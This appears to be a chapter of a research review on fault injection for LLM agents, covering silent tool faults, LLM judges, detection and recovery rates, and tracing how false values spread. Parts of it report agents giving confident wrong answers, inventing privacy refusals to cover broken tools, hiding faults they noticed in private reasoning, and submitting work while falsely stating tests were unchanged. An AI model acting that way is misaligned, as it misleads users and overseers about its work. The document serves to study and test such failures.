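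A judge may also appear to detect faults when it is only flagging runs at random. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs of a simulated support desk and added one error to each, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility. Four of the six error types left the agent's reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the error. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, which was inevitable, since the text was identical. The useful measure is therefore a difference:

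share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean counterparts flagged

For those four error types, the difference was zero. When Mohammadi told the same model to read and check every step, it flagged all of these faulty runs and none of 100 clean ones. However, it caught only nine of 50 of the agent's replies that contained an invented promise.

Step-by-step checking worked because the record of the run showed that the eligibility check was missing. A silent fault may leave no such trace. If the tool returned a change fee of $112 instead of $80, the fee in the agent's answer would match the fee in the tool's response. A judge reading the whole run would have no more evidence of an error than the agent had, so the tester needs to give the judge the true fee.

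Other results for LLM judges range from poor to fairly good. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), the best judge reached 54.5% accuracy on tool-use errors in research agents, and claims unsupported by the evidence were harder to identify than structural mistakes. Judges misclassified 9% to 24% of runs in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026). The judge used for *ParaAgent* (2026) agreed with human labels on 81% to 89% of verdicts, though all the verdicts concerned reference solutions. Cao and colleagues gave their judge the airline's or shop's policy, the correct outcome and the full transcript. They reviewed 131 of the hidden violations it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95%, depending on the model.

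Scores can also shift between repetitions. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench, where a language model writes new marking criteria for every run and then applies them. The agent's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation came from the agent, but a tester who used such a judge to compare faulted and clean runs could easily mistake a change in the criteria for an effect of the fault.

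### Combining the oracles

It makes sense to use code for every check that code can perform. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle, in which programs check the records first and a language model judges only qualities such as the clarity of a reply. The model cannot overrule a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases, and in the other 19 the benchmark was too strict. It therefore gave no false passes, which is what a search for silent failures needs. The team was testing its own design on its own tasks, however, so other benchmarks may do less well.

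For the flight change, the procedure would be:

1. Compare the final reservation, calendar and sent emails with the correct versions.
2. Extract every flight, date and price from the agent's messages, and compare them with the true values at that moment.
3. Give a person or a language model the true outcome, and ask only whether the agent told the customer about the problem.
4. Apply the table of outcomes, and mark a run as undecided if one of the observations is missing.
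5. Have people check a random sample, without telling them which runs contained a fault.

The sample in the last step should include clean runs and runs that passed every oracle. Reviewing only the flagged runs, as Cao and colleagues did with their 131 cases, shows how many alarms were false but not how many silent failures the judge missed.

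## What agents do with failed and corrupted responses

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave language models a calculator that returned wrong answers without any error message, and the models often accepted these answers. They found similar overtrust in a robot-planning task. Their models only had to accept or reject a single output when asked, whereas later experiments test whether an agent notices a problem unprompted during a longer task.

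In this later work, agents notice many silent faults, though far fewer than loud ones, and the rate varies a great deal with the fault, the model and the task. People often overstate this result by saying that agents do not notice silent faults.

### Error messages and wrong values

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model, which deliberates before it answers, and a standard model from the same family. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. The tasks used simulated tools such as a file system, a trading account, travel bookings and a car's controls. Each model attempted all 24 tasks twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults, and the Claude pair repeated the whole set with an extra line in the prompt. Every agent's prompt included an instruction to keep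 working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, but did not mention the experiment.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| A silent fault (altered value, shortened list or replaced field) | 374 | 58.8% |
| "Timeout" | 379 | 91.6% |
| "Tool unavailable" | 273 | 91.2% |
| "Unknown argument" | 284 | 91.2% |

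The three loud faults call for different responses (retrying, trying another approach, rewording the request), yet agents noticed them almost equally often, in 91.3% of trials overall. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay less attention to whether the content makes sense. The timeout and the silent fault are the fairest to compare because both typically occurred at the second tool call.

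Some of the 58.8% would have occurred without any fault, because agents also reported problems when the call had worked. If false alarms are equally likely in faulty and clean runs, the share of silent faults that agents really detected is:

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 43.7%

The same correction gives 88.1% for loud faults. By the corrected estimate, agents catch a little under half of the silent faults in these tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected rate is wide, from 45.7% to 71.2%, because some tasks made the error much easier to spot than others. An agent can notice an error if a fuel reading exceeds the size of the tank or an item disappears from a list it just read, but it has no such clue if a change fee is given as $112 instead of $80.

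### Why the records barely changed

Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it ended with the same records as a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs agreed 63.3% of the time, and recovery was clearly lower only when a tool was missing (39.9%). The rates for timeouts (59.6%), renamed parameters (59.2%) and silent faults (60.4%) were within the normal variation between runs.

Agents could recover from timeouts by retrying, since the fault occurred only once. Silent faults did little damage to the records because the injector altered only what the agent read, and most of what an agent reads ends up in its answer rather than in a later write. Suppose the agent reads the false fee of $112, passes it on to the customer and then changes the flight. The airline still charges $80 and the reservation is correct, so the trial counts as recovered, even though the agent told the customer the wrong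 price. The records would differ only if the false fee changed what the agent did, for example because the customer had asked it to change the flight only if the fee was less than $100.

A task-completion check can miss even errors that spread. Panthi and Abdelfattah injected faults modelled on real incidents and found that corrupted values spread in about one in five of the episodes where they could track them. About two-thirds of the episodes in which values spread still passed.

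### Noticing, changing course and recovering

Kraishan's data show only a weak link between noticing a fault and recovering from it. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and in 55.7% of those in which they did not. This raw comparison is misleading because silent faults were both the hardest to notice and among the least harmful to the records. Among trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed the fault had higher odds of recovering (odds ratio 1.51). When the analysis also adjusted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant.

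After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault. They nearly always changed the arguments, and made three or more identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of trials. *Taxi* (2026) reports similar behaviour after naturally occurring failures in four models that were reviewing security warnings in code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually adjusted the failed call, DeepSeek R1 usually switched to another tool, and hardly any agent repeated the same call exactly.

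The reasoning models in Kraishan's experiment noticed fewer faults than their standard counterparts but changed their next action more often. Each cell gives the reasoning model first:

| Family | Noticed the fault | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0% / 88.2% | 75.2% / 70.8% | 66.5% / 68.3% |
| DeepSeek | 78.6% / 82.5% | 74.6% / 65.9% | 38.9% / 42.1% |
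| Qwen3 | 67.5% / 84.0% | 92.6% / 74.8% | 44.2% / 46.6% |

Across all 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed course 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the pattern comes from Qwen3, the only family in which the differences in noticing faults and changing course are both clear on their own. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the calls never ran, and its results are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

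Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model think of another course of action more than it helps the model check a value. Another possible explanation is that reasoning models sometimes spotted the problem in their private deliberation but made a different call without mentioning it, which would count as not noticing. The higher rate of changed actions is compatible with this explanation.

### Partial data and confident wrong answers

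Kaynar and colleagues graded each agent's final answer against the truth, so their results show what came of the fault whether or not the agent remarked on it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 tasks that each required between two and seven tool calls. Every task had an alternative route to the answer. These are the outcomes of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault:

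| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 had similar success rates, five points apart, but about half of Haiku's failures were confident wrong answers, compared with about one in six of DeepSeek's. For a user who can't check the answers, this difference probably matters more than the gap in success rates.

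The type of fault mattered too, as this selection from the nine types shows:

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

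The 38.3% for partial results is probably an underestimate, because this fault changed nothing in more than a quarter of the runs in which it fired. Loud faults were safer, but about one run in seven with a permission error ended in a confident wrong answer, even though the agent had received an explicit refusal.

Kaynar and colleagues argue that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. In their analysis, the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ended in a confident wrong answer, and the model explains 3.8%. The larger figure for fault type supports their claim, but both figures are small, which leaves a large role for the task and for chance.

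The success rate after permission errors was low partly because the main experiment prevented agents from changing a file's permissions. Without this restriction, DeepSeek-V4 often repaired the file, and its success rate on these faults rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on only 4.2% even without the restriction. An honest failure may therefore mean that the agent had no permitted way to succeed, or that it had one and did not find it.

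### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for the way partial data leads to wrong answers. In the run where an agent reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750, the tool returned half of the table. The agent's only mistake was accepting that half, because it looked normal, without counting the rows or looking for another source. It then added up the rows correctly and reported the sum as the total for the whole table, so it did not invent a number in the usual sense.

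A natural alternative explanation is that agents make things up under pressure, after they have tried and failed several times to get the data. If so, wrong answers should be most common after many retries. Kaynar and colleagues found the opposite for faults that persisted:

| Retries of the same visibly failing call | Runs | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% |
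| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% |

This table counts against the pressure explanation, but it doesn't show that retrying protects an agent. A partial result does not visibly fail, so runs with partial data almost always fall into the first row and raise its share of wrong answers. For permission and login errors alone, the share of wrong answers stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

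Counting repeats of the faulted call itself is a clearer measure. Faults that return partial or malformed data fired in 609 runs, though the data may not have reached the agent in all of them. In 554 of these runs (91%), the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in a confident wrong answer. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps. It may well not have helped here, because the injector was set to degrade the result every time.

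The best evidence for silent ingestion comes from a further experiment in which Kaynar and colleagues varied only the content of the response, keeping the tool, the moment of the fault and its persistence the same. Agents gave confident wrong answers in 35.2% of runs with a misleading partial result, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with a denial, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%, so the smallest model often gave a wrong answer even when the tool had plainly refused.

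Kaynar and colleagues also removed the agents' written reasoning, so the agents produced actions directly. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with an increase in every model. This result and Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice less may both be right, because the experiments made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues tested the same agents with and without reasoning and graded their answers, while Kraishan compared reasoning and standard versions and graded their visible reactions. An agent could reach a better answer by reasoning without mentioning the fault.

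### Empty responses and false excuses

A partial table at least contains real data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested what a model does when the response contains nothing usable at all. Its main experiment made gemini-2.5-flash call a tool for one exact value, such as an account balance, in 688 requests. The model could retry, but it always received the same useless response. The benchmark counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value that the response did not support, or gave a false reason for withholding one:

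| Response | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout, with an error status | 0.0% |
| "OK", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", but empty | 8.1% |
| "OK", but without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "OK", but expired | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

An error status eliminated the problem for this model. The highest figures need some care, because answers that repeated the garbled text or the redaction mark as if it were the balance counted as dishonest. Such answers are wrong, but they would deceive fewer customers than an invented balance of $4,182.

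Truncated data was among the safest silent faults in this benchmark, although partial results were the most dangerous in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues. These results are compatible because truncation in this benchmark removed the value the user had asked for, which made the gap visible. The gap is harder to notice when an agent receives half a revenue table, because it can still calculate a total.

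Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, looked for another kind of silent failure, in which the agent blames a privacy or security rule that does not exist. If a medical records tool returns an empty response, the agent might tell a doctor that privacy rules prevent it from opening the file. The doctor then stops asking, and the operator sees what looks like proper caution while the tool stays broken.

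Singh tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B with 12 simulated business tools that returned a success code with empty, malformed or incomplete data. The agents made a false safety refusal in one of 396 valid runs. When the prompt also told the agent to prioritise privacy and data security, they did so in 15 of 380 runs (3.95%). Nine of the 15 refusals involved the medical records tool, and none involved a financial or stock-keeping tool. Singh describes this as a 15.6-fold increase. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because the starting figure rests on a single run.

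Agents much more often treated the useless data as an answer, which happened in 56.6% of the valid runs. This figure includes both a stated balance of $0 and replies such as "no profile data available". An agent that receives an empty list with a success code and reports "no orders found" has read the response correctly, because a working tool returns exactly that when a customer has no orders. If the lookup failed, the answer is still false and the user has no way to know, but this is a different kind of mistake from inventing a balance.

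Judges can also mislabel truthful refusals as false. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* included 336 further requests for information that the tool did not offer. An agent that declined for that reason was telling the truth, but a judge that did not account for the tool's limits could label the reason false. A person reviewed ten such labels and found all of them wrong. On the 688 requests that the tool should have been able to answer, false refusals made up at most 1.74% of responses.

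### When the agent should believe the tool

An agent that distrusted every tool response would avoid silent ingestion but would also be useless. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) injected no faults and tested the opposite risk, that an agent ignores a working tool. In 750 of the 1,000 tasks, the tool returned a value that differed from the one the model was likely to remember, such as a new share price, and the correct response was to use the tool's value.

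Grok-4.3 did best of 19 models, making a correct call and giving a faithful answer in 86.3% of these tasks. The most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B was not calling the tool, which happened in 11.8% to 28.5% of tasks. When the models did call a tool, they usually relied on its result. The two Llama 3.1 models ignored the result in 11.2% and 30.4% of tasks, but no other model did so in more than 5.5%, and no model invented details in more than 2.5%.

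Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, show the cost of that belief. They corrupted the results of a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. Their 14 models included members of the Qwen3, Gemini, Gemma, GPT and DeepSeek families. The first figure below is the share of runs in which a plausible falsehood reached the final answer. The second covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool:

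| Tool | All questions | Questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The tests by Soni and by Yang and colleagues can be indistinguishable to a model, because in both a tool returns something that contradicts the model's prior knowledge. A model that always accepted what its tools returned would do very well on one test and very badly on the other. Reporting only one score can therefore make the same model look reliable or gullible, depending on the test.

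The models repeated implausible values less often. When Yang and colleagues replaced a search's answer with the answer to an unrelated question, so that, for example, the results named "11" as the German chancellor, the models repeated such values in 12.6% of runs. The source also mattered. Six models used a false calculation in 40.2% of runs when it came from their own tool, but in only 1.8% when the same output appeared in the user's message. The conditions differed in other ways, such as whether the model had access to the tool, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models check a user's arithmetic more carefully than a tool's.

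Yang and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning and found that a model can detect a fault without reporting it. Two Qwen3 reasoning models gave a corrupted calculation as their final answer in some runs. In 88% and 96% of those runs, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict or some other problem with the result, and in 73% and 64% it contained the correct number. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user.

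Reasoning still helped on average. The larger Qwen3 model repeated false search results in 57.7% of runs when it reasoned first and in 75.7% when it did not, and the smaller one improved by a similar amount. This agrees with the experiment in which Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning. The results also show why a tester should not assume that an agent noticed nothing wrong just because it reported nothing.

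### Stronger models

Many of the models discussed so far were small or already old when the experiments were published. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested ten more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, on nine online-shopping workflows from industry. Each test began with a recorded history of tool calls, and the model took over at the point where a value was correct, silently wrong or replaced by an explicit failure. This gave every model the same fault at the same point and avoided the problem of agents that never reach the fault.

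| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Range of all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the correct value | 76.5% | 71.6% | 71.6–82.7% |
| Success after a silent fault | 40.3% | 36.3% | 27.7–40.3% |
| Success after an explicit failure | 50.7% | 52.6% | 50.7–56.4% |
| Noticed the silent fault | 33.6% | 28.0% | 20.8–33.6% |
| Noticed the explicit failure | 57.9% | 59.4% | 46.8–59.4% |

Silent faults cut success roughly in half, even for the best models. The noticing rates are much lower than Kraishan's, but this does not mean that newer models notice faults less often. Zhang and colleagues counted a fault as noticed only if the agent identified it and acted on it, which lowers the rates for both kinds of fault. Their agents had also inherited the earlier calls instead of making them, so they may have been less inclined to question those calls.

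Agents noticed a number in the wrong range in 34.2% of runs, but a category that was too broad or too narrow in only 9.9%. A wrong category looks odd only in context. For example, a tool might list "blockchain" as a customer's main interest, which is plausible unless the customer mostly watches local football.

Calling the tool again would have returned the correct value, but agents did this in only 147 of a possible 1,670 runs. When agents noticed the fault, they succeeded in 65.5% of runs where they called the tool again and 38.7% of runs where they did not. Some agents recovered the correct data but then made other mistakes. One reconstructed the correct timestamps of a broadcast and used them in its next call, then changed its own definition of the opening period and chose the wrong comment.

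Yang and colleagues also ran part of their search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four repeated the plausible falsehood in roughly half of the runs. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they repeated it 33% to 40% of the time. This is better than the average of the 14 smaller models, but the rate is still high.

Two studies of coding agents from October and November 2026 suggest how Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 4.8, handles errors that nobody injected. In *Omokage* (2026), which followed agents as they wrote fast programs for graphics chips, Opus 5.5 ignored or missed only 1.0% to 1.7% of the performance errors that an automated reviewer identified. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents including Opus 5.5 extended a program in stages, the agents never noticed an error from an earlier stage in 94.9% of cases. These errors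 arose in the agents' own work, so neither figure measures how agents handle false tool responses. But the large gap between the figures is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how often a model notices its mistakes.

Agents sometimes dismissed even clear warnings. In *FeatureArc*, the agent finished 367 stages with its own tests failing, and in 321 of them it attributed the failures to an unrelated or older problem. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes two similar cases, one with Claude Opus 5.5 and one with Claude Fable 5.1. Each model took over a project in which the test file had shrunk from 15 checks to four, so an accurate earlier report of a failing test no longer matched the file. Both models noticed the contradiction, decided the report was mistaken, and submitted their work, stating that the tests were unchanged.

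## Following the fault from step to step

In OpenStack, a fault in Nova can surface minutes later as an error from Cinder. To trace how it spread, an engineer would have to compare the components' messages with those of a normal run, but the order of messages varies between runs even when nothing is wrong.

Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Failure Propagation Analysis in Cloud Computing Systems*, introduce a method that automates most of the comparison:

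1. Add tracing code to the functions through which the components communicate. On OpenStack this took 20 lines of code in five functions.
2. Run the workload several times without a fault and record every message. Record the idle system as well, and ignore the background messages that appear there.
3. Give each type of message a symbol that stands for its sender and the service it calls. Each run then becomes a string of symbols.
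4. Inject a fault, run the workload again, and pick the reference run that is most similar to the faulty run.
5. Find the longest common subsequence of the two runs. This is the longest series of symbols that both contain in the same order, with or without other symbols in between. Any symbol outside it is a difference.
6. Use a statistical model of the other reference runs to discard differences that are normal.

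Step 4 measures how similar two runs are by dividing the length of their common subsequence by the square root of the product of the runs' lengths. The result is 1 for identical runs.

### A worked alignment

This invented example shows seven calls from the closest reference run beside the matching part of a faulty run, in which Nova never starts the machine.

| Reference run | Faulty run | Chance of this call at this point | Verdict |
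|---|---|---|---|
| Create machine | Create machine | | Match |
| | Network status update | 33% | Harmless |
| Connect to network | Connect to network | | Match |
| Network status update | | 50% | Harmless |
| Start machine | | 100% | Missing |
| Attach volume | Attach volume | | Match |
| Mount volume | | 100% | Missing |
| | Volume error | 0% | Extra |
| Reboot machine | | 100% | Missing |

Three calls match, so the similarity of these stretches is 3/√(7 × 5) = 0.51. The comparison alone finds six differences, but two of them are the same status update arriving at different times.

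The percentages come from a Markov model, which estimates how likely each symbol is, given the symbols before it. A simple Markov chain uses only the previous symbol. Cotroneo and colleagues chose a variable-order model, which can use a longer history when the reference runs contain one, because attaching a volume is normal only after a series of earlier operations.

Suppose there are 30 other reference runs. The status update came directly after the machine's creation in 10 of them, after the network connection in 10, and after the machine's start in 10. Its chance of following the creation is therefore 10/30, or 33%. In 20 runs the network connection came directly after the creation, and the update came next in 10 of those, which gives 50%. (These are simple counts. The actual algorithm also reserves some probability for symbols it has not seen, so its figures would differ slightly.)

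An extra call counts as an anomaly if its probability is below 20%, and a missing call if its probability is above 80%. By these thresholds, neither status update is an anomaly. The other four differences show that the machine did not start, so the volume could not be mounted, Cinder returned an error, and the script stopped before the reboot.

### How accurate the method was

Cotroneo and colleagues ran 2,137 fault-injection tests on OpenStack with three workloads, and 1,432 of them (67%) produced a failure. The table compares the simple comparison with the full method, which adds the Markov model:

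| Workload | Failures / tests | False alarms, simple | False alarms, full | Missed failures, simple | Missed failures, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New deployment | 449 / 945 | Over 6% | About 1% | 6.35% | 7.00% |
| Network management | 206 / 290 | Over 6% | About 1% | 0% | 0.91% |
| Storage management | 777 / 902 | Over 4% | About 1% | 0.88% | 1.37% |

The false alarm rate is the share of messages in a clean run that the method wrongly flags. A clean run of the deployment workload has about 243 messages, so the Markov model reduces the number of false alarms from about 15 to two or three, which an engineer can check by hand.

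A missed failure is a failed test in which the method found no anomaly. In these cases, a component exchanged its usual messages but didn't do its job. For example, it failed to delete a resource at the end of the script. The team read the logs and found that none of the missed failures had spread to another component, which is reassuring for a method meant to trace spread. However, a failure counted as found if the method identified a single correct anomaly, so the figures don't measure how much of a fault's path the method recovers.

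### Tracing an agent's calls and values

In an agent's trace, the name of each tool can serve as the symbol. The comparison would then show, for example, that the agent skipped its usual check of the reservation or searched for flights four times instead of once. Software for this comparison is at an early stage. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a program that records matching traces of clean and faulty runs, but its users still have to compare them by hand. *When Agentic Executions Fail* provides 275 recorded runs for testing programs that try to locate a fault. Its faulty and clean runs share the same inputs.

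The accuracy figures from OpenStack probably won't carry over to agents, because they come from a script that made the same requests every time. The 80% threshold is a particular problem. If an agent rereads the reservation after an update in only 60% of its clean runs, the method will never flag a faulty run where the agent skips that step.

Sequence comparison also can't detect a wrong value that passes through the normal calls. Suppose the fee tool returns $112 instead of $80:

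| Call | Clean run | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reservation | Tuesday's flight | Tuesday's flight |
| Look up the change fee | $80 | $112 |
| Move the reservation | Thursday's flight | Thursday's flight |
| Email the customer | "The fee is $80" | "The fee is $112" |
| Add a note to the customer's file | "Quoted $80" | "Quoted $112" |

All five calls match, so the comparison misses the fault, even though the false fee has reached both the customer and the airline's records. The tester therefore has to track values too. Searching every later argument, message and record for "112" turns up the email and the note. The tester should choose a value that appears nowhere else in the task, and run the same search on clean runs to check that it doesn't.

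This kind of search misses values that the agent calculated from the false one. If the agent adds the false $112 fee to a fare difference of $306 and quotes only the total of $418, a search for 112 will not match the total. The tester can calculate in advance the totals that the false fee would produce and search for those too.

The false value may also affect a decision without appearing again. For example, the agent may leave a reservation unchanged because of the customer's price limit. The value search might then find nothing, but the sequence comparison would show that the update was missing. Each method catches much of what the other misses, so it makes sense to use both.

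### How many runs it takes

The 63.3% agreement between clean runs in Kraishan's data is an average over six models. Agreement ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without its thinking mode to 41.7% for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 reasoning model.

Detecting a moderate effect against this much variation takes many runs. Suppose a fault lowers the share of runs that reach the reference state from 63% to 53%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs needed in each arm, meaning with the fault and without it:

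n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.63 × 0.37 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.10² ≈ 380

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The experiment therefore needs about 760 runs for one fault type and one model.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. Ten runs of one easy task give less information than one run each of ten different tasks. Kraishan had 384 clean runs on 24 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63.3% was 53.1% to 73.2%. About 90 independent runs would have given an interval of that width. If the same ratio held in the example, each arm would need roughly 1,600 runs. Using the same tasks in both arms recovers some of the lost precision, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out, but adding new tasks is usually better than repeating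 old ones.

Tracking a value takes far fewer runs, because a well-chosen false value almost never appears in a clean run. If $112 reaches the customer in 20% of faulty runs and in no clean runs, about 40 runs per arm give the same 80% power. The result is also easier to interpret, because an email quoting $112 was almost certainly caused by the injected fault, while a different final state could have many causes.

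### Lower scores under faults

The largest experiment with a realistic fault mix measured task scores but did not trace values between steps. Iannillo and colleagues did 1,350 runs, covering 25 tasks, two models and three agent frameworks (the programs that manage an agent's loop). They ran each combination three times without their proxy, three with the proxy injecting nothing, and three with the proxy injecting faults in the proportions they had found on GitHub. With the faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of ten.

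The faults that the proxy injected rarely stopped the agents from finishing a run. The agents completed at least 95% of runs in every combination without faults, and 88% to 97% with them. The faults therefore mainly lowered the quality of the answers that the agents delivered. On the runs completed under both conditions, the score fell by 57%.

The effect varied by task. Scores fell by 19% on a unit-conversion task, which a model can do without tools, by 82% on a national parks task that needed a long chain of calls, and by 97% on a task that used live data about video games.

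The frameworks differed less clearly. LangChain's agent lost 4.26 points in the statistical model. The agent from MCP-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the method for generating and scoring the tasks, lost 0.93 points more than LangChain's, and the agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK lost 0.84 more than LangChain's. Only the first difference was statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it would not have been significant after correction for multiple tests. The MCP-Bench agent also made more calls and so received 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain's, so it is hard to tell how much of its larger loss came from the framework's error handling and how much from the additional faults.

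The models were two versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its clean score. The estimated difference in share was −0.009, on a scale where 1 is the whole clean score, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The experiment therefore found no benefit from size, but it could easily have missed one. The interval is too wide to support the claim in the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance".

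Iannillo and colleagues treat the idea that longer chains of calls amplify the harm from faults as a hypothesis, because the poor result on the national parks task does not show that errors build up along the chain. Most of the faults were permanent error messages, and a tool that fails on every call can ruin a long task without passing false information from one step to the next. Among runs with at least one fault, the number of faults also made no measurable difference. Each further fault changed the score by +0.06 points, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.12.

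A lower score shows that a fault did harm, and so does Gurram's 22-point rise in errors. To show that the fault propagated, experimenters have to find the false information, or something that depends on it, at a later step.

### False values in later calls

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into chains of tool calls. The benchmark has 327 shopping tasks and 1,665 tools, and the agent has to search for the tools it needs. Each task requires at least five calls, with the output of one serving as the input to another. Some tools along the route to the answer are replaced with versions that return an explicit error, return a wrong value without an error, or do a related but different job. At least one working route to the answer always remains.

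For four models, they then checked whether the agent used the faulty tool's response as an argument in a later call. The agents never reused an error message this way, but they reused a silent wrong value in 42.2% of cases overall, 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. This is direct evidence that silent faults spread through an agent's calls and that the text of a loud fault does not.

Loud faults could still distort an agent's plan. An explicit error left the agent with no false value to pass on, but some agents kept searching for tools that would accept the failed call's output, as if the call had produced one.

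The 42.2% figure is a limited measure of harm because the benchmark rejects a call if one of its arguments comes from an unreliable tool. The figure therefore shows how often agents tried to pass a false value on, not how far it would have spread. Some of the values may also have been easy to spot, such as the paper's example of a refund status of "tuna".

Passing on a false value did not always lead to a silent failure. Among GPT-5.4's failed runs with blocked tools, 80.6% ended with a statement that it could not find the answer, although every task was solvable. Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong value in 71.7% of its failed runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 65.9%. A tester who measured only how far false values spread within a run would have rated GPT-5.4 worse than its users would.

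The paper's abstract emphasises a different result, that GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.90% to 11.36% when only the longest route remained. This mainly shows that the agent was bad at finding a long detour. When the one remaining route was of ordinary length, accuracy was about 30%. When only the type of fault changed, silent wrong values did the most damage to all four models tested.

Silent failures that arise naturally can also be traced. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks working on security-related tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures. The researchers followed missing security measures from the stage where they originated into later stages. Without injection, they first had to work out where each problem began, which an injector's log records automatically.

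### Spread between agents

When several agents share a task, one agent's output is another's input, so a mistake can spread between them much as a failure in Nova spreads to Cinder. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three such systems, mainly by altering the agents' prompts or the messages they sent. For each fault, they took the tasks a system had solved without injected faults and counted how many it could still solve.

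MetaGPT writes programs by passing work through a fixed sequence of agents. With a faulty plan, it still solved 55.9% of those tasks on GPT-5 and 43.8% on DeepSeek-V3. When one agent's message contained a plausible falsehood, it solved 45.3% and 23.3%, respectively. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents checks the answers and sends bad ones back for correction. With a faulty plan, it still solved more than 89% of its tasks on either model.

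The check only worked if the checking agent verified the answers. In another test, Jia and colleagues told that agent to trust the other agent's answers without verifying them, and put errors into those answers. Table-Critic still solved 70.6% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5. GPT-5 is the stronger model, but being better at following instructions made it less robust to this fault. It followed the corrupted instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and caught the errors.

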